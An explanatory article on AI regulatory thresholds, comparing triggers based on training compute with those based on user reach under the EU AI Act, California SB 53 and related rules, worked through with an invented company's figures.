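# Adjusting AI compliance thresholds when actual use differs from forecasts

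## Which AI obligations depend on compute or use, and where forecasts enter

Under many laws on artificial intelligence, when the computation behind a model or its number of users passes a set level, the company responsible has to test the model for dangerous behaviour, monitor it after release or report to an authority. This level is called a threshold. Some companies include similar thresholds in their own safety policies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) defines a threshold as a decision rule that compares a quantity with a value and puts whoever exceeds the value under more scrutiny.

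Lawmakers set the threshold, and companies and regulators hire staff for testing and checking, largely before anyone knows how big a model will be or how many people will use it. They therefore rely on forecasts, and a forecast that is off by a factor of ten can leave a popular model with almost no oversight, or leave a small company paying for unnecessary checks.

### What the thresholds measure

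Compute here means an amount of calculation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total used to train a model. Inference compute is the amount the trained model uses each time it answers or acts. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to its speed.

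The example from here on is an invented company that is building an AI assistant and expects 1 million monthly users. Its model has 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and will learn from 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives the rule of thumb that training compute for the usual kind of language model is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For this model, that is 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

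Running the finished model takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token. If each user uses a million tokens a month, a million users require 2 × 10^23 FLOP a month, and total inference compute overtakes training compute after 45 months. With 10 million users this takes four and a half months, and with 100,000 it takes more than 37 years. Training compute is the same in all three cases, so a rule based only on training compute treats the three companies alike.

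Actual use means the users, requests, inference compute or hours of operation that a company can measure after release. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) defines one such measure, reach, as the number of people who directly interact with a given model, and proposes counting it monthly. Reach includes someone who types a question into a chatbot but not someone who only reads an article the chatbot wrote, because otherwise nearly every internet user would fall within the reach of every major model.

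Most thresholds written specifically for AI have used training compute. The best-known is in the EU AI Act, which puts heavier duties on systemic-risk models. These are general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, with capabilities that match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. That figure was unchanged in the July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The provider of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists three further duties: assessing and reducing risks at EU level, reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model and its hardware against theft and misuse.

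President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, included a $100 million training-cost threshold. Thresholds based on user numbers come mostly from the regulation of online platforms. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, adds duties at 45 million monthly users in the EU.

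### On/off duties and proportional duties

An on/off duty applies in full above a threshold and not at all below it, while a proportional duty demands gradually more effort as volume rises. Most AI laws use on/off duties. For example, a model at 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP is presumed to fall under all of the EU's heavier duties, but one at 0.99 × 10^25 falls under none of them unless the Commission designates it or finds by other means that its capabilities are high enough.

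Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds are awkward, since most risks vary continuously and a threshold draws a sharp boundary, but they still regard them as necessary. Thresholds exempt small firms from burdens they may be unable to carry and let regulators concentrate on fewer cases. Some proposals soften the jump with tiers, though each tier's duties still either apply or don't. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, a US proposal, would have asked for registration and benchmark tests at lower compute, and for a safety plan and a permit at higher compute.

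Suppose the invented company must investigate complaints of serious harm. One user in a thousand complains each month, and one investigator can handle 100 complaints a month. The company plans for 1 million users, so it expects 1,000 complaints a month and needs ten investigators. The regulator rereads one case file in ten, which keeps one inspector busy.

A lawmaker could write this duty in either form. In the on/off version, every service with more than 500,000 monthly users must employ the number of investigators in the plan it filed before launch, and smaller services need not employ any. In the proportional version, every service must employ one investigator per 100,000 monthly users. If the service has exactly 1 million monthly users, both versions require the ten investigators in its plan.

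The EU's duty to assess and reduce risks applies only above a threshold, but it covers risks that come from the use of a model, so it plausibly requires more work for 10 million users than for 100,000. The Commission's summary of the duty gives no formula for how much more. A duty with an on/off trigger can thus grow roughly in proportion to use, in which case a company's forecast of its users matters even if the trigger doesn't depend on user numbers.

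### The developer's compute estimate

A developer has to predict how much compute its model will need, because that amount determines whether the duties apply. In the EU, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will exceed the compute threshold. Recital 112 of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, is based on the premise that developers can know this before training ends because they allocate the compute in advance.

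That premise becomes more reliable as training approaches. Erben and colleagues describe what a developer typically knows at each stage. Uncertainty is very high three to twelve months before training, when the developer plans its infrastructure. Small-scale trial runs two to six weeks before training give a more reliable figure. The developer becomes highly confident only when it commits its hardware, between two weeks and a few days before the start, and certain only after the run, which usually lasts two to six months. Companies that keep training a model indefinitely may have no single moment of commitment.

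The invented company's 9 × 10^24 FLOP is 10 percent below the EU threshold. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, the legal total covers fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data as well as the main run. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model on such later training. If the invented company had left a stage of that size out of its count, its true total would be 9 × 10^24 divided by 0.8, or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and it would have to meet the full set of duties.

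An underestimate like this affects the company first, because it has to build a compliance programme in a hurry. The regulator loses preparation time, and the public may get a model whose evaluators started late. An overestimate does less harm to everyone else. The company has paid for preparations it did not need, but the regulator has only set aside some staff time. None of this depends on the number of users, because the forgotten stage puts the model over the threshold whether it serves 100,000 people or 10 million.

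### The lawmaker's expected count

Anyone who writes a numerical threshold into law expects it to cover a certain number of models or services, often without stating that expectation. The expectation quickly becomes outdated. Erben and colleagues report that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, developers who train at a tenth of the threshold today will reach it in about a year and a half. According to the law journal article, two models had passed 10^23 FLOP in 2017, and more than 200 had done so by the time the article appeared.

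Forecasting is even harder. Erben and colleagues projected how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and the outer limits of their projections were 25 and 2,007. A regulator could handle 25 models with one small team, but would need something closer to a new agency to assess 2,007 thoroughly.

Models below the threshold can also become more dangerous than the lawmaker assumed, even if the count is right. According to research cited in the law journal article, better algorithms are estimated to have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. Capabilities that needed 10^25 FLOP when the lawmaker set the threshold may later need far less.

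In the invented market, suppose lawmakers set the threshold at 500,000 users because they expected five services to cross it, each with about a million users, and funded five inspectors. If every service attracts ten times its expected audience, many that looked too small will cross as well. If 40 services cross in total, each inspector has eight to cover, all of them larger than planned. This error first burdens the regulator and the small companies that suddenly owe duties meant for big ones. The public is then exposed to whatever problems the inspectors don't have time to catch. If audiences are instead a tenth of the forecast, the five expected leaders have 100,000 users each, so no service is covered and the inspectors have nothing to inspect. Whether the public loses anything then depends on whether a service of that size can do serious harm.

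### The expected volume of use

Even when the list includes the right models, deciding how much testing and monitoring to pay for depends on expected use, the hardest of these quantities to know in time. Bommasani and colleagues illustrate this with "determination time", the point when a quantity first becomes measurable. A developer can estimate compute before training but can measure a model's effect on the public only after release, when it is too late to ask for more careful handling of the training data, for example.

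The table shows how the hypothetical complaints duty applies in the planned case and in the two cases where the forecast was wrong. The last column assumes the company has hired everyone the proportional duty requires.

| Monthly users | Complaints a month | On/off duty, staffed from the plan | Proportional duty | Files for the regulator under the proportional duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million (planned) | 1,000 | 10 investigators, no backlog | 10 investigators | 100 |
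| 10 million | 10,000 | 10 investigators, 9,000 complaints unopened | 100 investigators | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 10 investigators until released, then none | 1 investigator | 10 |

When 10 million people use the service under the on/off duty, nine in ten complaints go unopened every month, so the public bears the consequences of the forecasting error. The company still complies fully because it employs the staff in its plan. The regulator receives its usual 100 files and may not notice the problem.

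The proportional duty moves most of this burden to the company, which has to hire 90 more investigators but has ten times the users to help pay for them. The backlog stays the same until it hires them. The regulator now receives 1,000 files but has only one inspector, so 900 go unread. A proportional duty does little for oversight if the regulator's budget is still based on the forecast. Röttger and colleagues raise a related worry about the EU, where supervising widely used models as well as highly capable ones could strain limited staff and expertise.

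With 100,000 users, the error usually hurts the company. Under the proportional duty, it needs one investigator but has hired ten, so it pays nine unneeded salaries until it can cut staff. Under the on/off duty, the outcome depends on the exit rule, which sets when a service or model that has fallen below a threshold is released from its duties. Immediate release saves the company money, but then no one is obliged to read the complaints that 100 people send each month. If release is slow, the company keeps ten investigators for work that one could do.

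Existing and proposed exit rules tend to keep obligations in place. Röttger and colleagues suggest a provider should keep reporting its user numbers until it can show it no longer meets the reporting threshold. Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider whose model the Commission has individually designated as posing systemic risk must wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

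### Four answers

One approach is to set the trigger in advance, based on a quantity that a developer can estimate before training, and keep it fixed regardless of later use. Another is to base duties on measured use, which can include adjusting a duty afterwards to match the actual volume.

A lawmaker can also keep measuring the same quantity but use a moving threshold, whose level changes by a formula or at scheduled reviews. In the EU, the Commission could change the compute figure through a delegated act, which amends parts of a law without a new legislative procedure. The remaining option is to base the duties on the size of the company or on what tests show its model can do, instead of on compute and user counts.

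## The case for fixing the trigger before a model is trained

Some duties are useful only if they begin early. A company that has to protect a model from theft must secure its computers before training, and a regulator that wants to examine a model before release needs time to find evaluators. Before training, the model has no users and cannot be tested, but the company can estimate the training compute from how many chips it plans to use and for how long.

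Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) made an early case for relying on this estimate in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*. A year later, in a similarly titled study, Erben and colleagues worked out how to measure the compute and when to report it. Heim co-wrote both papers, so the later one develops the argument but doesn't independently support it.

### What a compute figure offers

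The argument starts from scaling laws, the finding that a model's predictions about data it hasn't seen improve fairly steadily with more training compute. Better predictions tend to go with greater abilities, and greater abilities with more danger if someone misuses the model. These links are loose, and Heim and Koessler themselves call training compute a "very crude proxy for risk". They prefer it as a starting point because better measures, such as tests of dangerous abilities, are much harder to carry out and require a finished model.

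Training compute is also hard to manipulate. A developer can make a model do badly on a particular test, but it can't reduce training compute without weakening the model unless it finds a better training method. Heim and Koessler regard finding one as ordinary progress rather than evasion, but either way the regulator is left with an equally capable model below the threshold.

Training compute also tracks cost, so a compute threshold exempts most small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million. These estimates cover only chip rental for the main training run, at a price they call optimistic, and exclude staff and experiments. The protection for small firms weakens over time because the compute that a dollar buys on AI chips has doubled about every 2.1 years. If that continues, a fixed threshold will cost about half as much to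 reach after two years.

The main advantage for a company is that it can work out its duties while still designing the model, without guessing how many customers it will attract. The invented company, with its plan for 9 × 10^24 FLOP, can budget for compliance, trim its training data to stay well below 10^25, or decide that a better model is worth the extra duties. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece in an AI news publication, objects to basing the trigger on user numbers because a regulator can count users only after the model is released.

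### Two ways to estimate training compute

One method, which starts from the model's design, is the rule of thumb already applied to the invented company. Its factor of six consists of the two operations per active parameter needed to process a token and about four more for a further pass, which runs backwards through the model to work out how each parameter should change:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

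The word "active" matters because mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. If the invented company's model had 100 billion parameters but used only 20 billion per token, training it on 15 trillion tokens would take 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 9 × 10^24.

Erben and colleagues apply the formula to Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. It gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens. The formula leaves out the computation needed to relate the tokens in a text to one another, which grows with the length of the text. Meta mostly used texts of about 8,000 tokens, but about 5 percent of the training involved texts of 131,000 tokens. A detailed calculation that includes this computation gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP.

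The simple figure is about 6 percent lower, and both are around four times the EU threshold, so the choice of formula wouldn't affect Meta's duties. The same correction would raise the invented company's estimate to about 9.6 × 10^24, which is uncomfortably close to the threshold.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips reach. It is usually between 20 and 60 percent, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other's results. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. If they averaged 40 percent, they performed about 6.6 × 10^18 FLOP per second and needed about 72 days to reach 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP. This is consistent with Erben and colleagues' statement that large runs usually take two to four months.

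The hardware method gives a less certain forecast because it depends on how well the machines will perform. Suppose the invented company books 5,000 such chips for 52 days. At 40 percent utilisation, they will perform 9 × 10^24 FLOP. At 45 percent, they will perform about 1.01 × 10^25, and the company will cross the threshold if it keeps training until the booking runs out. If it stops after 15 trillion tokens, as planned, the higher utilisation only means that it finishes early.

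According to Erben and colleagues, the two methods usually agree, and differ by at most a factor of two even when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs. That is accurate enough to classify a model at four times the threshold, but not one just below it.

Having two methods also helps a regulator check a company's figure. Erben and colleagues want companies to report both results, and would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of misreporting. Cloud companies' billing records can provide another check, because they show how many chips a customer rented and for how long without revealing the model's design. But about 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe, a developer could split a run between several cloud companies, and some developers belong to the same company as their cloud provider. Billing records also show only the compute a developer has already used. Before training,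 an outsider can check the booking and the arithmetic, but can't check whether the company will stick to its plan.

### How a forecast becomes a duty in the EU

Under Article 52(1) of the AI Act, a forecast is enough to start the two-week period for notifying the European Commission. The period begins when a model meets the threshold in Article 51(2) "or it becomes known that it will be met", and the notice must include the information needed to demonstrate this.

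The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) say that a provider should estimate a model's total training compute before starting the large pre-training run, the main stage in which a model acquires its general abilities. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two-week notification period begins. If it is below, the provider must keep monitoring its actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the guidelines with an earlier draft by the law firm Orrick, notes that the draft had not dealt with notification in detail.

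In the notice, the provider reports its estimate to two significant figures and describes its method. The estimate has to be accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure, in the provider's best judgement. If the provider reported 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1 405B, the actual figure could be anywhere from about 2.7 × 10^25 to 4.9 × 10^25, well above the threshold. The invented company's 9 × 10^24 would give a range of 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, which includes the threshold.

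The Commission has no special rule for this situation. Its general test is whether the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold. If every value in the invented company's range were equally likely, the chance of crossing the threshold would be about 31 percent. It is unclear whether this is enough, because the Commission gives no percentage. Erben and colleagues recommend clear standards for how certain a provider must be.

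The rules on what compute to count can matter more than the margin of error. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They found that fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent and, apart from one small robotics model, at most about 14 percent, and they thought it impractical to measure again after every update. Erben and colleagues would include later training but not the compute used to generate reusable artificial training data. The Commission includes that compute unless the data are publicly accessible, and it also includes discarded attempts, so a company that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten has to count all 100. The company need not count safety evaluations, failed experiments with artificial data, or the training of a larger model whose outputs it uses to teach a smaller one. The Commission may change this list as technology evolves, so even a company that knows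 the threshold may be unsure of its own total.

The forecast triggers only the notice. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the heavier duties apply from the moment the model meets the compute threshold. At the training speed assumed above, Llama 3.1 405B would have passed 10^25 FLOP after about 18 days. Orrick points out that the guidelines contain little explanation of how the duties apply during development. A company in the middle of a training run therefore knows when to notify the Commission but has less guidance on what else it must do before release.

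A provider can also use its notice to argue that the model will not be among the most advanced. Because the model may not exist yet, the Commission accepts forecasts of its test results as evidence. It doesn't accept planned safeguards as a reason for exemption, because it considers that the risk remains and the provider must keep managing it. The duties continue while the Commission decides. If it agrees, they end when the provider is told of the decision, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

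### How early a developer can know

The planning stages described earlier come from a list of six "knowledge points" by Erben and colleagues, who also compare what a notice at each point would achieve. An earlier notice gives the regulator more time to prepare but is based on a less certain estimate.

| Knowledge point | Timing | What the developer has | Effect of giving notice then |
|---|---|---|---|
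| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Design ideas, approximate size, maximum available compute | Most time to prepare, but a very uncertain estimate |
| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Model design, amount of data, preliminary training plan | Early notice with basic details, still quite uncertain |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | A design and settings tested in small trial runs | More reliable estimate, though methods may still change |
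| Resource commitment | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and committed chips | High confidence, but little time before training |
| Training start | Day 0 | First measurements of actual compute | Direct measurement, but late for prevention |
| Training completion | After a run of 2–6 months | Final total | Complete accuracy, but too late for prevention |

Erben and colleagues recommend notice when a developer commits resources, before it has spent most of the compute. Elsewhere in the study, they say developers know one to three weeks before training, but suggest a first notice three to four weeks before it. The timings don't quite match, probably because little is public about how companies plan their runs. The study relied partly on informal conversations with employees.

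The law allows two weeks to give notice, which delays it further. A company that commits its chips three days before training could notify the Commission on the eleventh day of the run. If the run lasts two months, the Commission still has about seven weeks before training ends. That is enough if it needs four weeks to set up its evaluations, as in an example from Erben and colleagues, but the notice comes too late to influence how the run begins. Erben and colleagues propose that the developer send a more detailed report after training and another when the model is final.

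According to Recital 112 of the AI Act (on Mishcon de Reya's website), early notice is especially important for models that anyone will be able to download, because protective measures may be harder to apply after release.

The table doesn't fit developers that train a model continuously. Erben and colleagues suggest that these developers give notice when they commit to a training programme that they expect to exceed the threshold within a set period.

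### When the estimate turns out wrong

Suppose the invented company estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP, sends no notice, and then decides to train for longer. Under the Commission's guidelines, it must give notice within two weeks of learning that it will pass 10^25 FLOP, or within two weeks of passing it if it didn't know in advance. So an honest underestimate is not an offence if the company monitored its compute and reported in time.

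If a company fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model on its own and may fine the company. The heavier duties then apply retroactively from the moment the model met the condition. The Commission can also act if nobody knew the model qualified, according to the text on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* page.

The rules are less clear when a company predicts 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, notifies the Commission, and stops at 9 × 10^24. Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines' section on notification contains a procedure for withdrawing a notice. The existing ways to challenge a classification don't fit this case either. To get an exemption, a company must argue that its model meets the threshold but is exceptionally harmless, and this model doesn't meet it. Only companies whose models the Commission has individually designated can request a reassessment after six months.

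Under Article 51(2), though, the presumption applies only if the compute used exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so it presumably never takes effect for this model. The company would have to correct its notice and ask the Commission to leave the model off the public list of systemic-risk models, which the Commission must keep up to date. It would also have to keep tracking compute, since another 10^24 FLOP of fine-tuning would bring the model to the threshold. The lack of a procedure probably burdens the company with little more than some correspondence and whatever it spent preparing for the heavier duties.

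### California's rule on training that has begun

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) includes intentions in its definition of a frontier developer. The term covers someone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough compute. The threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. The compute total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training through trial and reward) and other material changes.

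Under California's definition, a company that began a run yesterday and intends it to reach 1.2 × 10^26 operations is already a frontier developer. Planning the run would not be enough, although in the EU the estimate alone would require a notice. If the run stops at 8 × 10^25, the company has not used enough compute and no longer intends to, so it apparently drops out of the definition without filing anything.

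However, the early status brings few immediate tasks. SB 53 doesn't require developers to announce planned training runs, and a frontier developer has until deployment to publish its report on a new model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the framework has to cover the security of unreleased models.

A frontier model is defined more narrowly than a frontier developer, because the definition covers only a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A company halfway through its first such run could be a frontier developer without yet having a frontier model. Developers must report serious incidents involving their frontier models, but it is unclear whether this would include the theft of a half-trained model.

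From 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions. Its criteria include how early and how easily a developer can tell whether the law covers it, and whether outsiders can verify this. Heim and Koessler see largely the same advantages in training compute.

### Changes after the estimate

The main objection to a trigger based on planned compute is that a model's abilities can change after the company makes its estimate. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act addresses part of this problem, stating that people may understand a model's full abilities better once it is on the market.

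If the original provider trains a model further, even after release, the guidelines treat the result as the same model, and the provider must keep monitoring its total training compute. Another company that trains the model further normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so another company could add 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the EU threshold for an entire model, and normally still not count as a provider. The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently exceed the one-third threshold, and describes the rule as primarily forward-looking.

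Changes that need little or no extra training are harder to catch. Heim and Koessler cite research in which improvements made after pre-training raised a model's abilities as much as using five to twenty times the training compute would have. At the lower end, the invented company's model would perform like one trained with 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, while its official total would hardly change. A developer can also improve a finished model's answers by spending more inference compute on each one, as OpenAI did with its reasoning model o1 in 2024. This adds nothing to the training compute.

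Erben and colleagues acknowledge that such techniques have weakened the link between compute and ability. They reply that companies further down the supply chain will adopt the techniques, which therefore fall outside a threshold meant for developers. This reply is weak because their own example, o1, came from the company that trained it. The Transformer piece suggests counting compute from reinforcement learning or even inference, or extending the duties to any model that performs as well as those above the threshold, though it calls the last idea "a bit of a fudge".

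The better defence is that the compute figure is needed only to identify which models deserve a closer look. Heim and Koessler call this an initial filter. In their view, a crude measure is acceptable if it triggers duties that are cheap or easy to reverse, such as notifying a regulator, testing the model, or taking precautions that the company can drop if the tests show they are unnecessary. Decisions about lasting restrictions should depend on the test results. They compare this to ecological risk assessment in the United States, where the Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level and studies the site thoroughly only if it does. Without such a filter, according to the Transformer article, every new model would need expensive tests that many start-ups could not afford.

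The filter argument works well for models that cross the threshold but turn out to be harmless, since their developers pay only for the notice and the tests. It doesn't help with dangerous models below the threshold, because no one has to test them. For those models, Erben and colleagues rely on the Commission's power to designate individual models, which it can use on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. But someone has to spot such a model first, and that may not happen until people are already using it.

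Crossing the EU's threshold also triggers more than a request for information, since all the heavier duties apply unless the provider wins an exemption. Heim and Koessler still consider the Act mostly consistent with their approach, and the Act leaves the choice of many safeguards to the later risk assessment.

A compute estimate doesn't reflect later use, so Heim and Koessler themselves suggest combining training compute with the number of users once a model is on the market, to catch the most widely used models.

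## The case for counting actual use

A rule based only on training compute treats the invented company's model the same whether 100,000 people use it or 10 million. Supporters of counting actual use think the law should treat these cases differently, because some harms arise only when very many people use the same model. They add that a model's ability increasingly depends on computing done after release. They also argue that a company that can count its users doesn't need to guess how many it will attract.

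### Harms that need a large audience

Röttger and colleagues start from the influence a chatbot has on what its users read and believe. A slight slant in its answers has little effect on any one person, but the same slant across millions of users can shift public opinion. In one of their examples, a model tends to argue against AI regulation when asked about it, and sways some of the people who ask. In another, a model reinforces gender stereotypes in the stories it writes.

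Any reasonably capable language model can be biased, and these harms come from its ordinary use. An old, cheap model with 50 million users could therefore matter more to public debate than a new one that was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP but has few customers.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) come to a similar view in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* by comparing AI law with the regulation of banks and online platforms. They object to the AI Act's focus on the most advanced models, noting that people have used image generators well behind the frontier to make fake nude pictures. They also describe a "moving target problem" in which an older model can lose its systemic-risk status because better ones have appeared, even though people use it exactly as before. They think the EU's Digital Services Act, which bases its heaviest duties on audience size, identifies systemic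 risk better. But they also worry about small AI systems inside critical infrastructure, and a count of users could miss those as easily as a compute threshold does.

Röttger and colleagues concede that reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes. If a model can help someone build a biological weapon, one user may be enough to cause a catastrophe. They expect the harms from reach to be less severe but think they are almost certainly happening already, whereas experts disagree about how likely the catastrophes are. They therefore propose reach as one criterion alongside compute and tests of ability.

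That seems like the right place for it. But their confidence about present harm rests on a plausible mechanism and hypothetical examples, and they don't measure how much any chatbot has changed its users' opinions.

### Computing that happens after release

Developers can make a finished model more capable by spending more inference compute on each answer or by building it into an agent that uses tools and remembers earlier steps. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that these techniques have shifted part of a model's ability from training to use. As an illustration, it suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might require only 10^24 in one that uses much more compute per answer. These figures are not measurements, but a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be at a tenth of the EU threshold.

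Ansari then examines how the EU AI Act, President Biden's revoked executive order and the UK's emerging code of practice for frontier AI treat inference compute. All three use training compute, and none attaches duties to inference compute. Only the AI Act is binding law, so the survey is small. California's SB 53 fits the same pattern, since its compute total covers training and later changes to the model.

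Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon already record the tokens in every request, because they charge by the token. They also separately count the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. A lack of measurement therefore doesn't explain the gap. According to Ansari, a regulator that required such records could expect companies to comply fairly soon.

Lawmakers who want to regulate by volume have nevertheless counted people. One likely reason is that total inference compute doesn't show whether a model has a large audience or a few heavy customers. The invented company's model needs 2 × 10^23 FLOP a month to serve 1 million people who each use a million tokens. It would need the same amount to serve 10,000 programmers who each use 100 million tokens running agents. Anyone worried about slanted political answers would want to supervise the first service much more closely than the second.

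Privacy may also matter. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries intrudes on users in a way that monitoring a training run does not, although a monthly total of tokens would reveal little about anyone. Lawmakers also had a precedent in platform regulation, which already counted users.

A user count therefore answers the argument about audiences but mostly not the argument about ability. The 10,000 programmers might get far more capable work out of the model than the million casual users, yet they would barely affect the count. To capture that difference, a law would need to account for the computing a model does per answer or per task.

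### How Röttger and colleagues would count

The proposal sets one threshold for which companies must report their user numbers and another for when a model's audience is large enough to count towards systemic-risk status.

The duty to report would fall on the host, meaning the company that makes a model available to users, whether or not it developed the model. A host would first count its users across all the general-purpose models it offers. Röttger and colleagues expect a sensible reporting threshold to be in the thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of hosts. They prefer this to a threshold based on staff or revenue because a tiny firm can serve many people.

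Each reporting host would then count the users of each model separately, in a way that depends on how people reach it:

- For a website or app with accounts, it counts the registered users who send the model more than N requests in a period T.
- Where no account is needed, it counts the IP addresses (the network addresses from which requests arrive) that send more than N requests. This is less exact, since one person may use several addresses.
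- For an API, the connection through which other companies' software sends requests to the model, it counts the account holders who make more than N requests.

T would be one month. Röttger and colleagues don't set a value for N, but they want it to be above one, to exclude people who try a model only once, and low enough to include casual users. The count would cover only users in the EU.

The API figure has an obvious weakness, because one account holder may be a company with millions of customers of its own. Röttger and colleagues solve this by having that company report too. Suppose the invented company has reached its planned 1 million users, 900,000 with accounts and 100,000 without, and also sells API access to 2,000 customers. One of these runs a tutoring app with 3 million users. The invented company can see only 1,002,000 users. The tutoring firm, as a host, reports its 3 million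 for the same model, and the regulator adds the two reports together:

900,000 + 100,000 + 2,000 + 3,000,000 = 4,002,000

The model's reach is four times what its developer can observe, and the developer's forecast could have been perfectly accurate without revealing this. The total includes some double counting, because it counts the tutoring firm as an API customer in addition to the firm's users, and it counts twice any student who uses both apps. Röttger and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible, which is clearly true of the API customers here but less certain for people who use one model through several products.

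Hosts would send the regulator a simple monthly file with one line per model. The regulator would add up each model's figures and compare the total with the second threshold, which Röttger and colleagues would probably set in the millions. They expect only a few models to cross it, because those models would have most of the users.

They considered two ways to avoid relying on company reports and rejected both. Public signs of popularity, such as downloads or search traffic, don't show how many people use a model in a given month, let alone how many of them are in the EU. People surveyed may know they use ChatGPT but rarely know which model is answering them, which matters because the AI Act regulates models. Surveys large and frequent enough to follow changes in use would also be expensive.

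Nobody yet knows how many hosts there are or how many people use each model, so a lawmaker who chose the two thresholds today would be guessing. Röttger and colleagues propose starting the reporting several months before fixing the exact thresholds or imposing any further duties. The claim that a count replaces a guess is strongest here, because the regulator could see how many models each possible threshold would cover and budget for that number.

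Under the exit rule for reporting, a host must keep reporting until it can show that it is below the threshold, which requires little more than a monthly file. Röttger and colleagues say only that the systemic-risk status itself would need regular reassessment, perhaps monthly, as models gain and lose users. A model near the threshold could then become subject to the heavier duties and be released from them several times a year, unless lawmakers added a waiting period.

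They leave open whether the AI Act already allows the Commission to demand such reports. They also acknowledge that a criterion based on reach would burden more companies, could draw attention away from the most capable models, and might be politically contentious where people see bias as a social question rather than a safety problem.

### Laws that already count users

Existing laws differ in what they count, over what period, and in how a company gets out again.

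| Rule | Quantity | Period averaged | Duty triggered | Exit rule | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | 10,000 registered business users in the EU; registered end-users, with no figure | None stated | The Commission may designate the model, which brings the systemic-risk duties | Provider may request reassessment after six months, with new reasons | In force |
| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly active users in the EU | Past six months | Yearly risk assessment, measures to reduce risks, yearly independent audit | One uninterrupted year below the threshold, then four months | In force |
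| California SB 942, original version | More than 1 million monthly visitors or users | None stated | Detection tool and labels for AI-made images, video and audio | None stated | Applied from 2 August 2026; threshold removed on 30 September 2026 |
| California AB 853, large online platforms | More than 2 million unique monthly users | Preceding 12 months | Find, display and preserve information about where content came from | None stated apart from the 12-month period | Applies from 1 January 2027 |

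Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists what the Commission must consider before it designates a model that has not qualified through its own capabilities. Most of the list concerns the model itself, such as its size, training data and test results, but the last two criteria in the text in Prighter's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* concern users. The Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. It must also consider the number of registered end-users, for which the annex gives no figure.

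Unlike the compute threshold, the 10,000 figure doesn't trigger the heavier duties by itself. Passing it satisfies only one criterion on a list, and the Commission still has to decide whether to designate the model.

The wording also does not measure actual use. A model that a cloud marketplace offers to 10,000 registered business customers might meet the presumption on its first day, before any of them has sent a request. The tutoring firm in the example, which has 3 million students, counts as one business user.

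It is uncertain whether a popular model of middling ability can be classified as posing systemic risk because of its reach. Röttger and colleagues think this is legally feasible, because Annex XIII mentions reach and, according to the Act's introductory recitals, systemic risk grows with it. Hacker and colleagues read the Act more narrowly. Because its definition of systemic risk covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, they conclude that the Annex XIII criteria apply only to such models. They regret this result and want lawmakers to change the text. Their reading seems to fit the current wording better, since a list of criteria for applying a definition can hardly widen it.

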